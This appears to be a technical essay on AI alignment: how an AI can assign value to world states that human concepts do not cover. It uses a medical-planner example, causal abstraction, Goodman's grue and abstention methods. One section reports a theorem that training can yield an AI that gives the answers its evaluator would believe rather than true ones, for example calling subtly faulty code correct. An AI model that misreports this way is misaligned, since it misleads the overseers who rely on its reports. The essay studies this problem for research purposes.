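# Valuing states that human concepts do not cover: what an AI may infer from human values

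## World models, concept maps and the states they leave uncovered

A world model is the set of states that an agent distinguishes, together with its beliefs about how those states change and how they respond to actions. People and many AI systems plan with world models, but their models may differ. A doctor thinks about a patient in terms of organs, symptoms and days in hospital, while an AI that plans treatments may track thousands of quantities that medicine has no words for. People hold their values in terms of their own model, so an AI meant to serve those values has to apply them to the states in its model. AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, can treat this as a translation problem, in which each AI state inherits the value of the corresponding human state. This works for some states, but others have no sound translation, and it is unclear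 what, if anything, the AI may infer about their value from the human values it knows.

An AI cannot skip the translation by inferring human values directly from behaviour. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) describes a woman, Alice, who prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a closed courtyard, and Alice does not know that she can reach it through an unlocked building, so she buys her coffee at the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows the whole city will conclude that she prefers fast food. In maze simulations of this situation, an algorithm that inferred only the walker's rewards confidently drew this false conclusion, while one that inferred both the rewards and the walker's picture of the maze avoided it.

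Rane and colleagues show that the loss in performance can be as large as γR/(1 − γ)² times the mismatch between the two models' transition probabilities. Here R is the largest reward and γ is the discount factor, which sets how much future rewards count. With γ = 0.9 and R = 1, a mismatch of 0.1 can cause a loss of up to 9, while the most any policy can collect is 10. An AI therefore needs a person's model to infer their values correctly, and the values it infers cover only the states in that model.

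### Carrying a utility function across

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), de Blanc sets out a way to carry such values over. His agent starts with a world model (he calls it an ontology) on which its programmers have specified a utility function U. The agent then learns that a different model describes its surroundings better. An agent schooled in classical physics, for instance, may have the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which it understands through the movement of atoms. After a switch to quantum physics its model may contain no atoms at all. His solution is a function φ from the new model back to the old one, and a new utility

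U'(s) = U(φ(s)).

The stochastic function φ maps each state s of the new model to a probability distribution over states of the old model, and U'(s) is the average of U under that distribution. If the new model is the AI's and the old model is the human's, φ is a concept map that translates AI states into human states.

To find φ, de Blanc requires that each model be able to simulate the other. The map φ translates a new state into the old model, the old model predicts the result of an action, and a second map translates that result back. The outcome should resemble the new model's direct prediction. The same should hold with the roles reversed, and the two models' predictions of what the agent's sensors will show should match. The total mismatch is measured by a sum of Kullback–Leibler divergences, which measure how badly one probability distribution approximates another, and a search adjusts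 both maps to make the sum small.

In his test case, an agent believes that a corridor has four cells, wants to stand at the right end, and then discovers that there are five cells. The best map from ten runs of a simple hill-climbing search sent the two new end cells to the old end cells and their neighbours to the old neighbours. The middle cell had no obvious counterpart, so the map sent it to the second old cell with probability 0.503 and to the third with probability 0.496. The new utility was 1 at the right end and 0 everywhere else, as one would hope.

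If the programmers had instead wanted the agent in the third of the four old cells, the same map would have given the new middle cell a utility of about 0.5. Nobody expressed a half-strength preference. The number comes from an ambiguity in the map, and an agent that maximizes U' cannot distinguish that ambiguity from a half-strength preference.

In the corridor example, as in any other, φ gives every new state a set of probabilities over the old states. These must sum to 1, and there is no entry for "none of these", so U' assigns a utility to every new state, however poorly it fits the old model. This matters more when the new states are stranger than those in the corridor example. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. In his closing section, he imagines a single model in which the designers give utilities for only some of the states. The agent should then generalize the utility function to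 the rest, but he leaves open how it would do this.

### When a concept map is valid

If φ answers everywhere, one needs a separate test of where to trust it. The theory of causal abstraction, which studies when a coarse causal model faithfully summarizes a fine one, supplies such a test. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, compare what two models predict under interventions, that is, when someone reaches into the system and sets a variable. The coarse model is an "exact transformation" of the fine one if the fine model's predictions, once translated, equal the coarse model's predictions for the translated intervention. Their standard case is a gas. One can compute how heating changes the motion of some 10²² molecules and then work out temperature and pressure, or one can reason about temperature and pressure from the start,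 and the results agree. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, describe the condition as two routes from one starting point that must end at the same place. For an agent in state s that takes action a, it reads

φ(T(s, a)) = T_H(φ(s), ω(a)),

where T gives the next state in the AI's model, T_H the next state in the human's, and ω translates the AI's actions into human terms. The left side acts and then translates. The right side translates and then acts.

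The covered region is the set of AI states where this equation holds for every action under consideration. Each state s in this region receives the transferred value U(φ(s)). All other AI states are uncovered.

A test of prediction can justify a transfer of value because people who value a state also expect certain things to come with it. Someone who values good health, for example, expects to be able to work next month. Where the equation holds, those expectations are also true of the AI's state, so the person is right about what they are valuing, at least as far as their own model goes.

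In the corridor, acting first and translating first give the same result for every step only when the agent starts at one of the two ends. If it steps left from the new right end, acting first takes it to the fourth new cell, which translates to the third old cell. Translating first puts it at the old right end, and a step left also leads to the third old cell. If it steps left from the middle, acting first takes it to the second new cell, which translates with certainty to the second old cell. Translating first gives an even chance of the second and third old cells, and after the step an even chance of the first and second. The results also differ when the agent steps towards the middle from the second or fourth new cell. The three cells between the ends got sensible utilities only by luck, because U happened to be 0 on every old cell that they could have stood for.

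Validity also depends on which actions we allow. If the agent may take two steps in a row, validity fails even at the ends of the corridor. Rubenstein and colleagues stress that their own examples stop being exact under a larger set of interventions. At the other extreme, Beckers and Halpern show that two completely unrelated models count as exact transformations of each other if the only permitted intervention is to do nothing and only one starting situation has any probability.

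They also give an intermediate case, in which a fine model describes an object by velocity, height and mass, and a coarse one by kinetic and potential energy. Setting all three fine quantities at once translates into the coarse model. Changing only the mass does not, because the coarse model treats this as doing nothing, yet both energies change. Forbidding that intervention makes the map valid again. Human concepts have proved reliable under the interventions that humans can make. If an AI can separately change a quantity that used to change only along with others, a reliable concept may no longer hold, even in a situation that looks entirely ordinary.

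Researchers who study the insides of neural networks have begun to map the regions that concepts cover in practice. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) recalls early work that looked for the largest set of inputs on which an abstraction holds perfectly. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, turn the idea into a diagnostic. They trained a small language model, GPT-2-small, to evaluate the formula "(p and q) or r", and one site inside the network seemed to hold the answer. But when they copied the site's contents from one input's run into another's, the output changed as this hypothesis predicted only about 78 per cent of the time. The hypothesis almost always held on inputs where "p and q" is false, because the answer there is r and the site tracked r. It broke down where "p and q" is true. The 78 per cent average had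 combined a region where the concept was right with one where it was wrong, and Li and colleagues could then train a classifier to predict which region a new input would fall in.

Such a classifier is evidence but not a guarantee. In *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025) define interpretability by a commuting condition between a model's inference and its user's, and note that success on a sample of inputs does not guarantee success on others. Checking every input is infeasible, since a picture of a hundred black-or-white pixels already has 2¹⁰⁰ configurations, about 10³⁰. They propose checking a much smaller set of concepts that carry all the relevant information, which helps only if one has such a set.

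### A guarantee of translatability, and its limits

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when an agent can be sure that its concept will translate into another agent's model without having seen that model. Two agents, Alice and Bob, each explain the same observations with their own hidden variables, called latents. The theorem assumes that they predict the same joint distribution for two observables, and that the observables are independent given either agent's latent. Under these assumptions, Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob uses, if and only if each observable alone suffices to determine hers. A latent that makes the observables independent and can be determined from either one is called a "natural latent".

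If each observable on its own determines Alice's latent, then her latent is information the two observables share. Bob's latent must capture all the information they share, so it determines Alice's. The condition is also necessary, because Bob could choose either observable as his latent, and Alice's guarantee covers those choices only if each observable determines her latent.

The usual example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. It can be determined from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and given the temperature, distant chunks are approximately independent. Every human concept of this sort can be computed from the AI's latents, however alien those latents are. This perhaps includes the concepts behind a large part of ordinary vocabulary.

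But natural latents do not always exist, and the theorem assumes agreement about the observables, which is doubtful for states that no human has encountered. Wentworth and Lorell show that small violations of the theorem's conditions leave only a small uncertainty about Alice's latent given Bob's. In their worked example, with two batches of a thousand coin flips, the bound is about 0.12 bits. But this uncertainty is an average weighted by probability, so rare failures barely change it. If the translation were a fifty-fifty guess in one situation in a thousand, that would add only a thousandth of a bit. A planner that searches for extraordinary outcomes will seek out such situations, so an ambitious AI would most need the approximate guarantee in the cases where it is weakest.

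### Three kinds of uncovered state

States fall outside the covered region for different reasons, and the reason affects which remedy has a chance.

Some states in the AI's model have no human counterpart. The quantum states of the agent that wanted a steady temperature may be examples, and so may a state that depends on a variable the human's model has always held fixed. The formal definitions do not identify such states. Beckers and Halpern require every state of the coarse model to correspond to at least one state of the fine model. But their map, like de Blanc's, is a function, so it assigns every fine state to a coarse state, even when the human's concepts do not cover it.

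Other states have several equally good counterparts. The middle cell of the corridor is the clearest example. The human's model contains relevant judgements about these states, but they may conflict. U' averages them, which is one of several possible policies and needs a justification.

The third kind of state has a single obvious counterpart, but that counterpart leaves out a difference that matters. Doctors once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, and experiments in which diets raised it gave contradictory results. Rubenstein and colleagues attribute the contradiction to the concept itself. Total cholesterol combines LDL, which promotes heart disease, and HDL, which protects against it, so two diets can raise the total by the same amount and have opposite effects. Xia and Bareinboim's *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) states the general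 rule, called the abstract invariance condition, that two fine-grained states may not share one coarse description if they have different downstream effects.

They also propose a repair for cases that break the rule: treat the coarse description as a distribution over the fine states behind it. In their example, an analyst groups two insurance plans together as "cheap", although one leads to an approved claim with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. If the two plans are equally common, a cheap plan leads to an approved claim half the time on average. But an agent that always picks the second plan succeeds with probability only 0.1, even though its choice is still described as "cheap". The repair works well for prediction but is risky as a basis for value, because an optimizing agent changes the proportions on which the average depends.

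Lossy counterparts are also the hardest to notice. The commuting condition exposes the loss when some action makes the dropped feature affect a variable in the human's model, so the test must include every action the AI can take. For example, a room full of invisibly small machines looks like an ordinary room until somebody switches them on. If no action could connect a feature to the human's variables, the test would not detect its loss, even though a person might still care about it.

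Finding the uncovered states is therefore a separate research problem. From here on, we assume it is solved and every uncovered state is flagged, including the lossy ones that the equation alone would miss. The open question is what an AI may claim about the value of a flagged state and what it should do about that state.

### A medical planner

The running example is an AI that plans treatments and describes each patient by two numbers: organ function x, from 0 to 10, and the fraction m of the organ's tissue that synthetic material has replaced, from 0 to 1. Doctors and patients have experience with replacement up to m = 0.2. Their judgement is settled in that range, where the value of a state equals x, but not above it. The AI has found three plans.

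| Plan | Organ function x | Synthetic fraction m | Covered? | Transferred value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0.1 | yes | 6 |
| B | 9 | 0.9 | no | none |
| C | 8 | 0.3 | no | none |

A concept map that returns x and ignores m would give 9 for plan B, 8 for C and 6 for A, so the planner would choose B. This map has been right about every covered patient, and it may be right about B too. But a patient whose organ is nine-tenths synthetic might be a case for which medicine has no concept. He might fit "recovered" and "on life support" equally well. Or "organ function 9" might be accurate but leave out something that made function worth having. The numbers x and m do not determine which of these is true, and many value functions agree with x up to m = 0.2 but diverge beyond it.

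We can compare the planner's options on three criteria. One is safety, which is how bad the worst outcome an option allows is. If the planner may choose B based on its x alone, the human judgements do not limit how bad the result could be, because they do not cover anything past m = 0.2. If it may choose only A, the outcome is worth 6.

Competitiveness is how little useful performance an option loses compared with an AI that acts freely on uncovered states. That AI chooses plan B and achieves an organ function of 9, so an option that chooses plan A loses 3 points, and one that reaches plan C loses 1. This matters because hospitals, firms and governments choose between systems, and few may choose a cautious planner that performs much worse than a reckless one.

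Faithfulness is how closely the value assigned to a state matches what the human meant or would endorse. These two standards can conflict. A doctor who spoke of organ function may have meant the function of living tissue, since no other kind of organ was available when she learned the term. But she might well endorse counting a synthetic organ's function if she saw a healthy patient who had one. Assigning plan B a value of 9 would then match what she would endorse but not what she meant.

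## What judgements about familiar states imply for unfamiliar ones

Many value functions fit the doctors' settled judgement that a covered patient's state is worth x, his organ function. Three of them are:

- U1 = x
- U2 = x if m ≤ 0.5, and 0 otherwise
- U3 = x(1 − max(0, m − 0.2))

U1 depends only on how well the organ works. U2 would suit a doctor who thinks a patient with a mostly synthetic organ has not recovered at all. U3 takes off a tenth of the value for each tenth of the tissue replaced beyond m = 0.2.

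| Plan | x | m | U1 | U2 | U3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0.1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| B | 9 | 0.9 | 9 | 0 | 2.7 |
| C | 8 | 0.3 | 8 | 8 | 7.2 |

Judgements about more covered patients would not help the AI choose between these functions. All covered patients have m ≤ 0.2, where the three formulas return the same number, so every judgement is equally likely under all three. By Bayes' rule, the odds between two hypotheses change only when the evidence is more likely under one of them. An AI that thinks U1 twice as probable as U2 after a million patients must therefore have thought so before seeing any judgements.

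Nor do the judgements limit how far the candidates can diverge. For any number v, the function

x + (v − 9) · max(0, m − 0.2)/0.7

agrees with the doctors on every covered patient and gives plan B a value of exactly v. Any limit on the value of plan B must therefore come from an assumption about which extensions to take seriously.

### Green, grue and organ function

The philosopher Nelson Goodman posed the same puzzle about ordinary predictions. He called an object "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The record therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two hypotheses imply different colours for emeralds first examined after that date.

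Goodman argued that we can't dismiss "grue" just because its definition mentions a date, since whether a word's definition needs a date depends on the language we start from. Let "bleen" apply to objects that are blue if examined before the date and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue if examined before the date and bleen otherwise.

This matters for an AI because its model may start from different quantities than ours. Suppose the medical planner stores z = x(1 − max(0, m − 0.2)) instead of x. For covered patients, z equals x. In the planner's terms, U3 is z, while U1 becomes z/(1 − max(0, m − 0.2)). If the doctor and the planner each pick the function without the odd correction, the doctor picks U1 and the planner picks U3. The same problem arises for any scheme that weights candidate functions by description length.

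Goodman answered that people rightly project predicates with a long record of successful use, such as "green". "Organ function" has such a record and z does not, which favours U1. But the record ends at m = 0.2, and "total cholesterol" also had a good record before doctors had to split it.

The analogy is imperfect because anyone can check the emerald's colour by waiting for the date to pass and looking at it. A hospital can carry out plan B and see how the patient does, but no instrument can measure whether the result was worth 9.

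### Inferring values from other values

People care about far more outcomes than they ever reveal an attitude to, so a machine learning what they want has to infer the rest. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) calls this the value generalization problem. He values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, for example, but has never had occasion to run away from one. Statistical methods can fill some gaps, as when Spotify predicts which unfamiliar bands a listener will like, but they need precedents, and an outcome that has never occurred has none. A more capable AI can bring about more such outcomes, which makes the problem worse.

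His solution starts from the fact that people predict each other's values all the time, even without precedents. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin does not want a scorpion in the bedroom either, because it would threaten the cousin's health. Many values derive from others in this way, and de Font-Reaulx writes the value of an outcome o as

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ).

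Here r(o) is the value of o for its own sake. Impact(o, xᵢ) is how much o, compared with its absence, changes the expected value the person gets from a further outcome xᵢ. If having the flu is worth −10, not having it is worth 0, and a vaccine lowers the risk from 0.3 to 0.1, then being vaccinated is worth −1 − (−3) = 2, even if nobody has judged its value directly.

This offers a way to tell U1 from U2. If doctors value organ function only because it lets patients work, walk and live without pain, and the AI predicts that plan B will let its patient do all of this, then the value 9 follows and the AI can rule out U2. The reasons behind the scores can sometimes separate candidates that the scores alone cannot. De Font-Reaulx points out that a standard utility function leaves out these reasons. It can record that a woman values both being vaccinated and being free of flu, but not that she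 values being vaccinated because it helps keep her free of flu.

The method still needs r, which we may not be able to infer from familiar cases. Every covered patient with good function has also had a mostly living organ. The doctors' 6 for plan A might come entirely from what the function makes possible, or half from that and half from the patient's organ still being mostly his own. Both accounts fit every covered patient, but plan B gets 9 on the first and 4.5 on the second. The method therefore works best where the consequences for things people already value outweigh any plausible r, as in a large catastrophe.

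Another difficulty is that the formula uses the person's own probabilities. A doctor has no beliefs about life with a nine-tenths synthetic organ, so the AI has to use its own predictions. It then calculates the value she would assign if she believed those predictions, which may differ from any value she holds now. De Font-Reaulx leaves open the closely related question of whether an AI should help a person to smoke if he wants to only because he wrongly thinks smoking is harmless.

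### The iteration argument

Some researchers hope to avoid these difficulties by teaching an AI only human concepts and leaving the values to humans. The AI would answer factual questions about its plans, such as "Is the patient healthy?", and people would decide what to do. Finding a person's concepts inside an AI's model is called ontology identification. The iteration argument is meant to show that a tool that did this automatically and with a guarantee of safety would need to know human values.

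The argument starts with a yes-or-no question and a set C of cases in which it has a definite answer. C contains an easy set E, in which people always answer correctly, and people can also tell whether a case belongs to E. An AI called the predictor forecasts what sensors will show, and computes many intermediate quantities along the way. A second program, the reporter, answers the question from those quantities. An automated ontology identifier is a method that builds a reporter from a predictor and a finite number of correctly answered cases from E. The reporter must meet two requirements:

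- It is conservative: whenever it answers yes, the true answer is yes. It may answer no by mistake.
- It is helpful: it answers yes in at least one case outside E.

Each requirement is trivial to meet alone, since a reporter that always answers no is conservative and one that always answers yes is helpful. To keep the task fair, the method is required to succeed only when the predictor "does useful computation", meaning that some simple function of its intermediate quantities would be a reporter that is both conservative and helpful.

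Let B₀ be the easy cases whose answer is yes, and B₁ the cases in which the new reporter answers yes. Both sets contain only cases whose true answer is yes, so their union does too. The cases that B₁ adds now have known answers, so they can join the easy set. One can then train another predictor, perhaps on different sensors, and apply the method to the larger easy set to extend it again.

The central claim is that at a fixed point of this process, where another round would add nothing, the reporter answers every case in C correctly. This assumes that for every easy set that contains the original one but not all of C, someone can find a predictor that does useful computation. A round adds nothing only when no such predictor exists. By assumption, this happens only when the easy set has grown to all of C, and answers within the easy set are correct.

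Taken literally, the assumption is too strong. If an easy set contains all of C except one case, and the answer to that case is no, then no reporter can be both conservative and helpful, so no predictor qualifies. The assumption therefore holds only if every case outside the original easy set has the answer yes. A small change fixes this by requiring a suitable predictor only while some yes case remains outside the easy set. The process then stops once it has collected all the yes cases, and the reporter can safely answer no to everything else.

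The rest of the argument is informal. When people meet something new, they often adjust their concepts, and how they adjust them depends on their goals. At one paragliding event, the organizers distinguished licensed pilots from unlicensed ones. Then a very experienced pilot without a valid licence arrived from another country. The organizers could have extended their categories in several reasonable ways, and they chose one that served their purposes.

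An identifier that extends human concepts faces the same choice. If it extends them without limit, it settles in advance how people would adjust them. If it stops in time, it must detect the situations that would make people want to adjust them, which also depend on their goals. But its training data contained only answers to factual questions, so it is unclear how it could have learned what people value. The argument's proponents think that no such identifier can exist, but they don't claim to have formally proved this. They found no contradiction in the definitions and did not prove that the process ever reaches a fixed point.

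### The mirror-imaged dog

The hardest part is knowing when to stop extending judgements about familiar states to unfamiliar ones. For example, a surgical robot might find a plan that turns a pet dog's entire body into its mirror image, down to the molecules. Every organ would work perfectly. But many of the molecules in living things have left-handed and right-handed forms, and a mirrored body cannot live on any food on Earth, so the dog would starve. An owner who had never heard of handed molecules would have called the dog healthy, and even an autopsy would show normal organs.

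Moving the dog across the room or turning it around is also a simple geometric change, and it does no harm. Mirroring a diamond does no harm either. So no single list of dangerous transformations works for every object, and the AI seems to need to know what people want from dogs and from diamonds.

An AI that refused to judge anything unlike its training data would refuse to judge the mirrored dog, but perhaps also a diamond in a new position. One could instead ban all sophisticated plans, but this would greatly reduce competitiveness.

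The commuting condition for concept maps handles these cases better. The owner's model predicts that a healthy dog will thrive if she feeds it, while the AI's model predicts that the mirrored dog will starve. Because these predictions disagree, the mirrored dog is an uncovered state. The mirrored diamond meets the condition because the two models' predictions agree for anything its owner might do with it.

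This test needs only the owner's model and the AI's, not a list of human values. This partly answers the claim that knowing when to stop requires knowing our values. But the test still uses those values indirectly, because people mostly keep track of things they have had reason to care about. The test can also miss a difference that no action reveals, and then only the owner's values can determine whether that difference matters.

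### Replies to the iteration argument

One reply is that the argument changes what C means partway through. At the start, C contains only cases where the question has a definite answer, so it may exclude a diamond ground to dust inside the vault. Yet the conclusion concerns cases that force people to revise their concepts. If C includes these cases, the argument needs a much stronger version of the assumption that suitable predictors always exist, which we already had little reason to believe. If C excludes them, a reporter could be right about all of C without being able to predict how people would revise their concepts.

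This reply seems right about the proof, which covers only cases with definite answers. It also changes what the dog example shows. Once people learn about the molecules, almost everyone will agree that the dog is not healthy in the sense that matters to its owner. The difficulty was a missing fact, and nobody had to choose a new meaning for "healthy". The reply does not explain how the reporter will recognize that a case lies outside C.

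That problem would be smaller if the reporter could answer "ambiguous". It would only have to avoid answering "yes" in ambiguous cases. A planner tasked with keeping a diamond safe could then look for a plan in which the diamond is clearly safe, without having to classify a diamond that has been taken apart and put back together. Similarly, one can avoid futures in which people burn in a volcano without being able to decide whether every possible arrangement of molecules is a person.

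This weakens the argument considerably, since a tool no longer has to answer everything to be useful. But the easy set contains no ambiguous cases, so a reporter trained on it could draw the line at m = 0.2, at 0.5 or nowhere, just as the value functions do. Some extensions are surely harmless, such as the logical consequences of answers people have already given. Deliberately drawing narrow boundaries is one way to build on this, though it may exclude good plans along with bad ones.

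Critics also object that iteration adds no evidence. The new labels come from the old ones, so a reasoner who had already drawn every justified conclusion from the original data would learn nothing from them. Proponents accept this, but reply that the rounds might be steps in a long calculation that extracts what the data already implied. Such a calculation can help only as far as the easy cases imply something about the rest, so it cannot help choose between the three value functions, because the data on the covered patients do not distinguish between them.

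Iteration can even make things worse, because it treats guesses as being as reliable as the original answers. If each round adds one label that has an independent 99 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all the new labels are right after a hundred rounds is only 37 per cent. Training several reporters on different sensors and accepting only the answers they agree on does not rule out errors. If one reporter learns from scans and another from blood tests, but both learn only from patients with m ≤ 0.2, they can make the same mistake about plan B. It would be more sensible to lower confidence as cases get further from the labelled ones.

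Another problem is that even infinitely many successful rounds need not reach a fixed point. Suppose that in each round the planner extends its judgement to a slightly higher synthetic fraction, first by 0.05, then by 0.025, halving the step each time. Every round is helpful, and may be conservative too. But the fraction approaches 0.3 without reaching it, so the process never covers plan C, let alone plan B. One could require each round to settle a fixed share of the remaining cases. At 10 per cent a round, only about half a per cent would remain after fifty rounds. But this is a much stronger requirement than settling at least one new case per round.

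These replies greatly weaken the claim that a small safe step leads to unlimited extrapolation, but they don't affect a more direct argument against a guarantee, which needs no iteration. For plan B, the answer to "Is this outcome worth at least 6?" is yes under U1 and no under U2. The easy cases are the same under both, so a reporter that must never wrongly say yes has to say no. Software can still learn to tell cats from dogs in photographs it has never seen, but such software comes with no guarantee that it will never err, and the new photographs are usually much like the old ones. Learning beyond the easy cases is possible, but a guarantee requires assumptions about which extensions could be correct.

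### A theorem on honest reporting

Even if a question has a definite answer and the AI knows it, judgements about familiar cases may not be enough to make the AI report it. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a result of this kind in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, using causal influence diagrams. These are graphs whose arrows run from causes to effects, with special nodes for an agent's decisions and reward.

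They call an answer honest if it is the one the agent itself considers most probable. An evaluator, who may be a human, rewards the answers during training. A different sort of agent, the evaluation simulator, gives the answer that the evaluator would believe. The theorem has four conditions:

- The agent earns its reward when its answer matches the evaluator's best guess.
- The evaluator makes no mistakes under any of the conditions used in training.
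- The evaluator does make mistakes under some conditions outside training.
- The training method is indifferent between all agents that perform optimally under the training conditions, so it may produce any of them.

Under these conditions, training may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. The proof compares the goal of giving the most probable true answer with the goal of matching the evaluator. As long as the evaluator is always right, the same behaviour is best for both goals. An agent that always tries to match the evaluator will therefore do perfectly in training, and an indifferent method may produce it. When the evaluator errs, the two goals require different behaviour.

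Friedl and colleagues give the example of an AI that learns to judge whether computer code is correct. A human engineer labels all the training examples correctly. Later the AI is given code with a fault too subtle for the engineer to spot. Its training did not determine whether it would report the fault or call the code correct, as the engineer would.

The structure is the same as with U1 and U2, except that the choice is between two goals the AI might acquire. The result is also about what may happen. The theorem does not apply to a training method that inspects the AI's internals, or that reliably favours honest agents for some other reason, because such a method is not indifferent. A stronger result holds if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict. Every agent that performs optimally is then dishonest, though the proof needs some further technical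 conditions, including that the agent's answers affect nothing in its environment except its reward.

The theorem assumes that the agent's model and the true model of its environment contain the same variables, that the agent is not mistaken about what it observes, and that each question refers unambiguously to one variable. So it does not apply to questions about uncovered states, for which the human may have no variable to ask about, but it shows that a difficulty remains even without a mismatch of concepts. Friedl and colleagues themselves ask what an honest answer would be when a question's variable corresponds to nothing in the agent's model.

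### What kind of claim an AI may make

Whether there is anything to report about the value of plan B depends on what kind of thing that value is. Ideas from philosophy and AI research can be used to form several views on this, and each view allows a different kind of claim.

Perhaps the value is a fact that nobody knows yet. De Font-Reaulx treats an outcome's value this way, as the judgement the person would make on encountering it, even if she has never thought about it. One extension is then correct, but the AI does not know which. It may assign probabilities to the candidates and use their weighted average as an estimate. If U1, U2 and U3 are equally probable, the estimate for plan B is (9 + 0 + 2.7)/3 = 3.9. But the covered patients provide no evidence that the three are equally probable. If the AI cannot defend its probabilities on other grounds, it may claim only a range from 0 to 9,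 and even this assumes that one of the candidates is correct.

The concept may also be indeterminate at m = 0.9. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann said that most empirical concepts have an "open texture", meaning that however well they work, people have not fixed their use for every possible situation. For example, our use of the word "cat" does not settle whether an animal that looked like a cat but grew to a gigantic size would still be one, because we never needed it to. Unlike ordinary vagueness, as in "heap", open texture can be present in a concept that has never caused any trouble, and "recovered" may be such a concept.

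One can still make true statements here using Kit Fine's supervaluation theory, which he developed for vague language. On this theory, a statement is true if it is true on every admissible way of making its words precise, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither. Suppose that U1, U2 and U3 are the admissible ways of making "value" precise for these patients. "Plan C is worth at least 7" is then true. "Plan B is better than plan A" is neither true nor false, since U1 ranks B higher and the others rank A higher. Some comparisons hold even where the values are indeterminate. For example, plan B is at least as good as a similar plan with m = 0.9 and an organ function of 7, which the three functions value at 7, 0 and 2.1.

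On this view the AI may state the range but no longer the average, because "Plan B is worth 3.9" is false under every admissible reading. The figure 3.9 made sense as an estimate when there was an unknown fact and further information might show which candidate was correct. If no candidate is correct, there is nothing to estimate. The range also has a weakness, which is that somebody must specify which readings are admissible. If nobody can rule out a function that values plan B at −1,000, the range becomes so wide that the AI has claimed almost nothing.

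A third possibility is that the value does not exist until somebody decides it, as with the foreign pilot's place in the paragliding event. Until then, the AI may make only conditional statements. If the patient and his doctors decide that synthetic tissue counts fully, plan B is worth 9, and if they adopt the discount in U3, it is worth 2.7. The AI might predict their decision accurately, but that would not give it the authority to decide.

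The reason a state is uncovered suggests which view fits. The mirrored dog's human counterpart, a healthy dog, left out a fact, and people soon agree once they know it. Indeterminacy is a more natural description when several counterparts fit equally well, as with the middle cell of the corridor. If a state has no counterpart, people may have to decide how to value it. But this is only a rough guide, and for plan B we cannot tell from x and m which view is right.

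An AI in this position can still make the conditional statement, because it is true on all three views. Anyone who adopts U1 must give plan B a 9, whether adopting it means discovering a fact, sharpening a concept or making a decision. To give a range, the AI also needs a complete list of candidates. For a single estimate, it needs all of this plus probabilities it can defend, and there must be an unknown fact to estimate. If the AI has no candidates, as may happen with a state unlike anything in the human model, it cannot make even the conditional statement and is not entitled to claim anything about the state's value.

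## Abstaining from a value

An AI that has no basis for valuing a state can decline to assign it a value. Engineers have studied such abstention since the 1950s, when they wanted character-reading machines to set aside characters they would probably misread. Their theory explains when a system should abstain. A planner needs more than this, because it still has to act when it has assigned no value to some of its plans.

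### The reject rule

Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) gives the best rule for a system that sorts cases into classes and may reject a case instead. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, c for a rejection and 0 for a right answer. If the most probable answer has a probability r of being wrong, its average penalty is r. The system should therefore reject the case if r is greater than c, and answer otherwise.

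Raising c increases the system's coverage, the share of cases it answers, but also its errors. The cases it newly answers have r close to c. If raising c from 0.10 to 0.11 adds 2 per cent of all cases, about a tenth of the new answers will be wrong, and the share of all cases answered wrongly will rise by about 0.2 percentage points.

The rule needs a value for r, and *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* explains that one can plug in estimated class probabilities to get it. For the medical planner, the answer to "Is plan B worth at least 6?" is yes under U1 and no under U2 and U3. If the three functions are equally probable, "no" has a one-in-three chance of being wrong, so the planner rejects the question when c is 0.2 and answers "no" when c is 0.4. If U1 has a probability of 0.9, the planner answers "yes" in both cases. This brings back the original problem, because the covered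 patients fit either set of probabilities equally well.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probability estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Separate thresholds worked better on remote-sensing images, but nobody can check the value of plan B the way someone can check what a satellite image shows.

### Abstaining without probabilities

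Some learning methods don't need probabilities over the candidates. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, define a learner that starts with a set H of hypotheses, one of which is the true function. An adversary chooses inputs one at a time, and for each input the learner either predicts the output or answers "I don't know". It must meet two conditions:

- Every prediction is within ε of the true output. A single larger error makes the whole run a failure, and the probability of failure is at most δ.
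- The number of "I don't know" answers stays within a bound that depends on ε, δ and H, and ideally grows only polynomially as the task gets harder.

After each "I don't know", the learner observes the true output, perhaps with some noise.

If H is finite and there is no noise, a simple algorithm meets both conditions. The learner keeps every hypothesis that fits the observations so far and predicts only when they all agree. When they disagree, it answers "I don't know", sees the true output and discards the hypotheses that got it wrong. This removes at least one hypothesis each time, so the learner abstains at most |H| − 1 times. In one of the paper's examples, one patron of a bar starts a fight whenever he is present, unless a certain other patron is there to keep the peace. With ten patrons, learning the outcome for each possible group separately could take 1,024 abstentions, while eliminating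 hypotheses takes at most 90.

If its hypotheses are U1, U2 and U3, the planner would predict 6 for plan A and abstain on plan B. The functions assign plan C values of 8, 8 and 7.2, so the planner could answer 7.6 if an error of 0.5 is acceptable, and would otherwise abstain. If somebody revealed that plan B is worth 2.7, only U3 would remain and the planner could value every later patient.

Both of the method's assumptions are doubtful here. The first is that the true function is in H, and Li, Littman and Walsh leave open how to drop this requirement. The second is that the learner sees the true output after it abstains. For the planner, this means asking a human for the value of plan B. Without the human's answer, the planner learns nothing from abstaining, and there is no limit on how often it will abstain.

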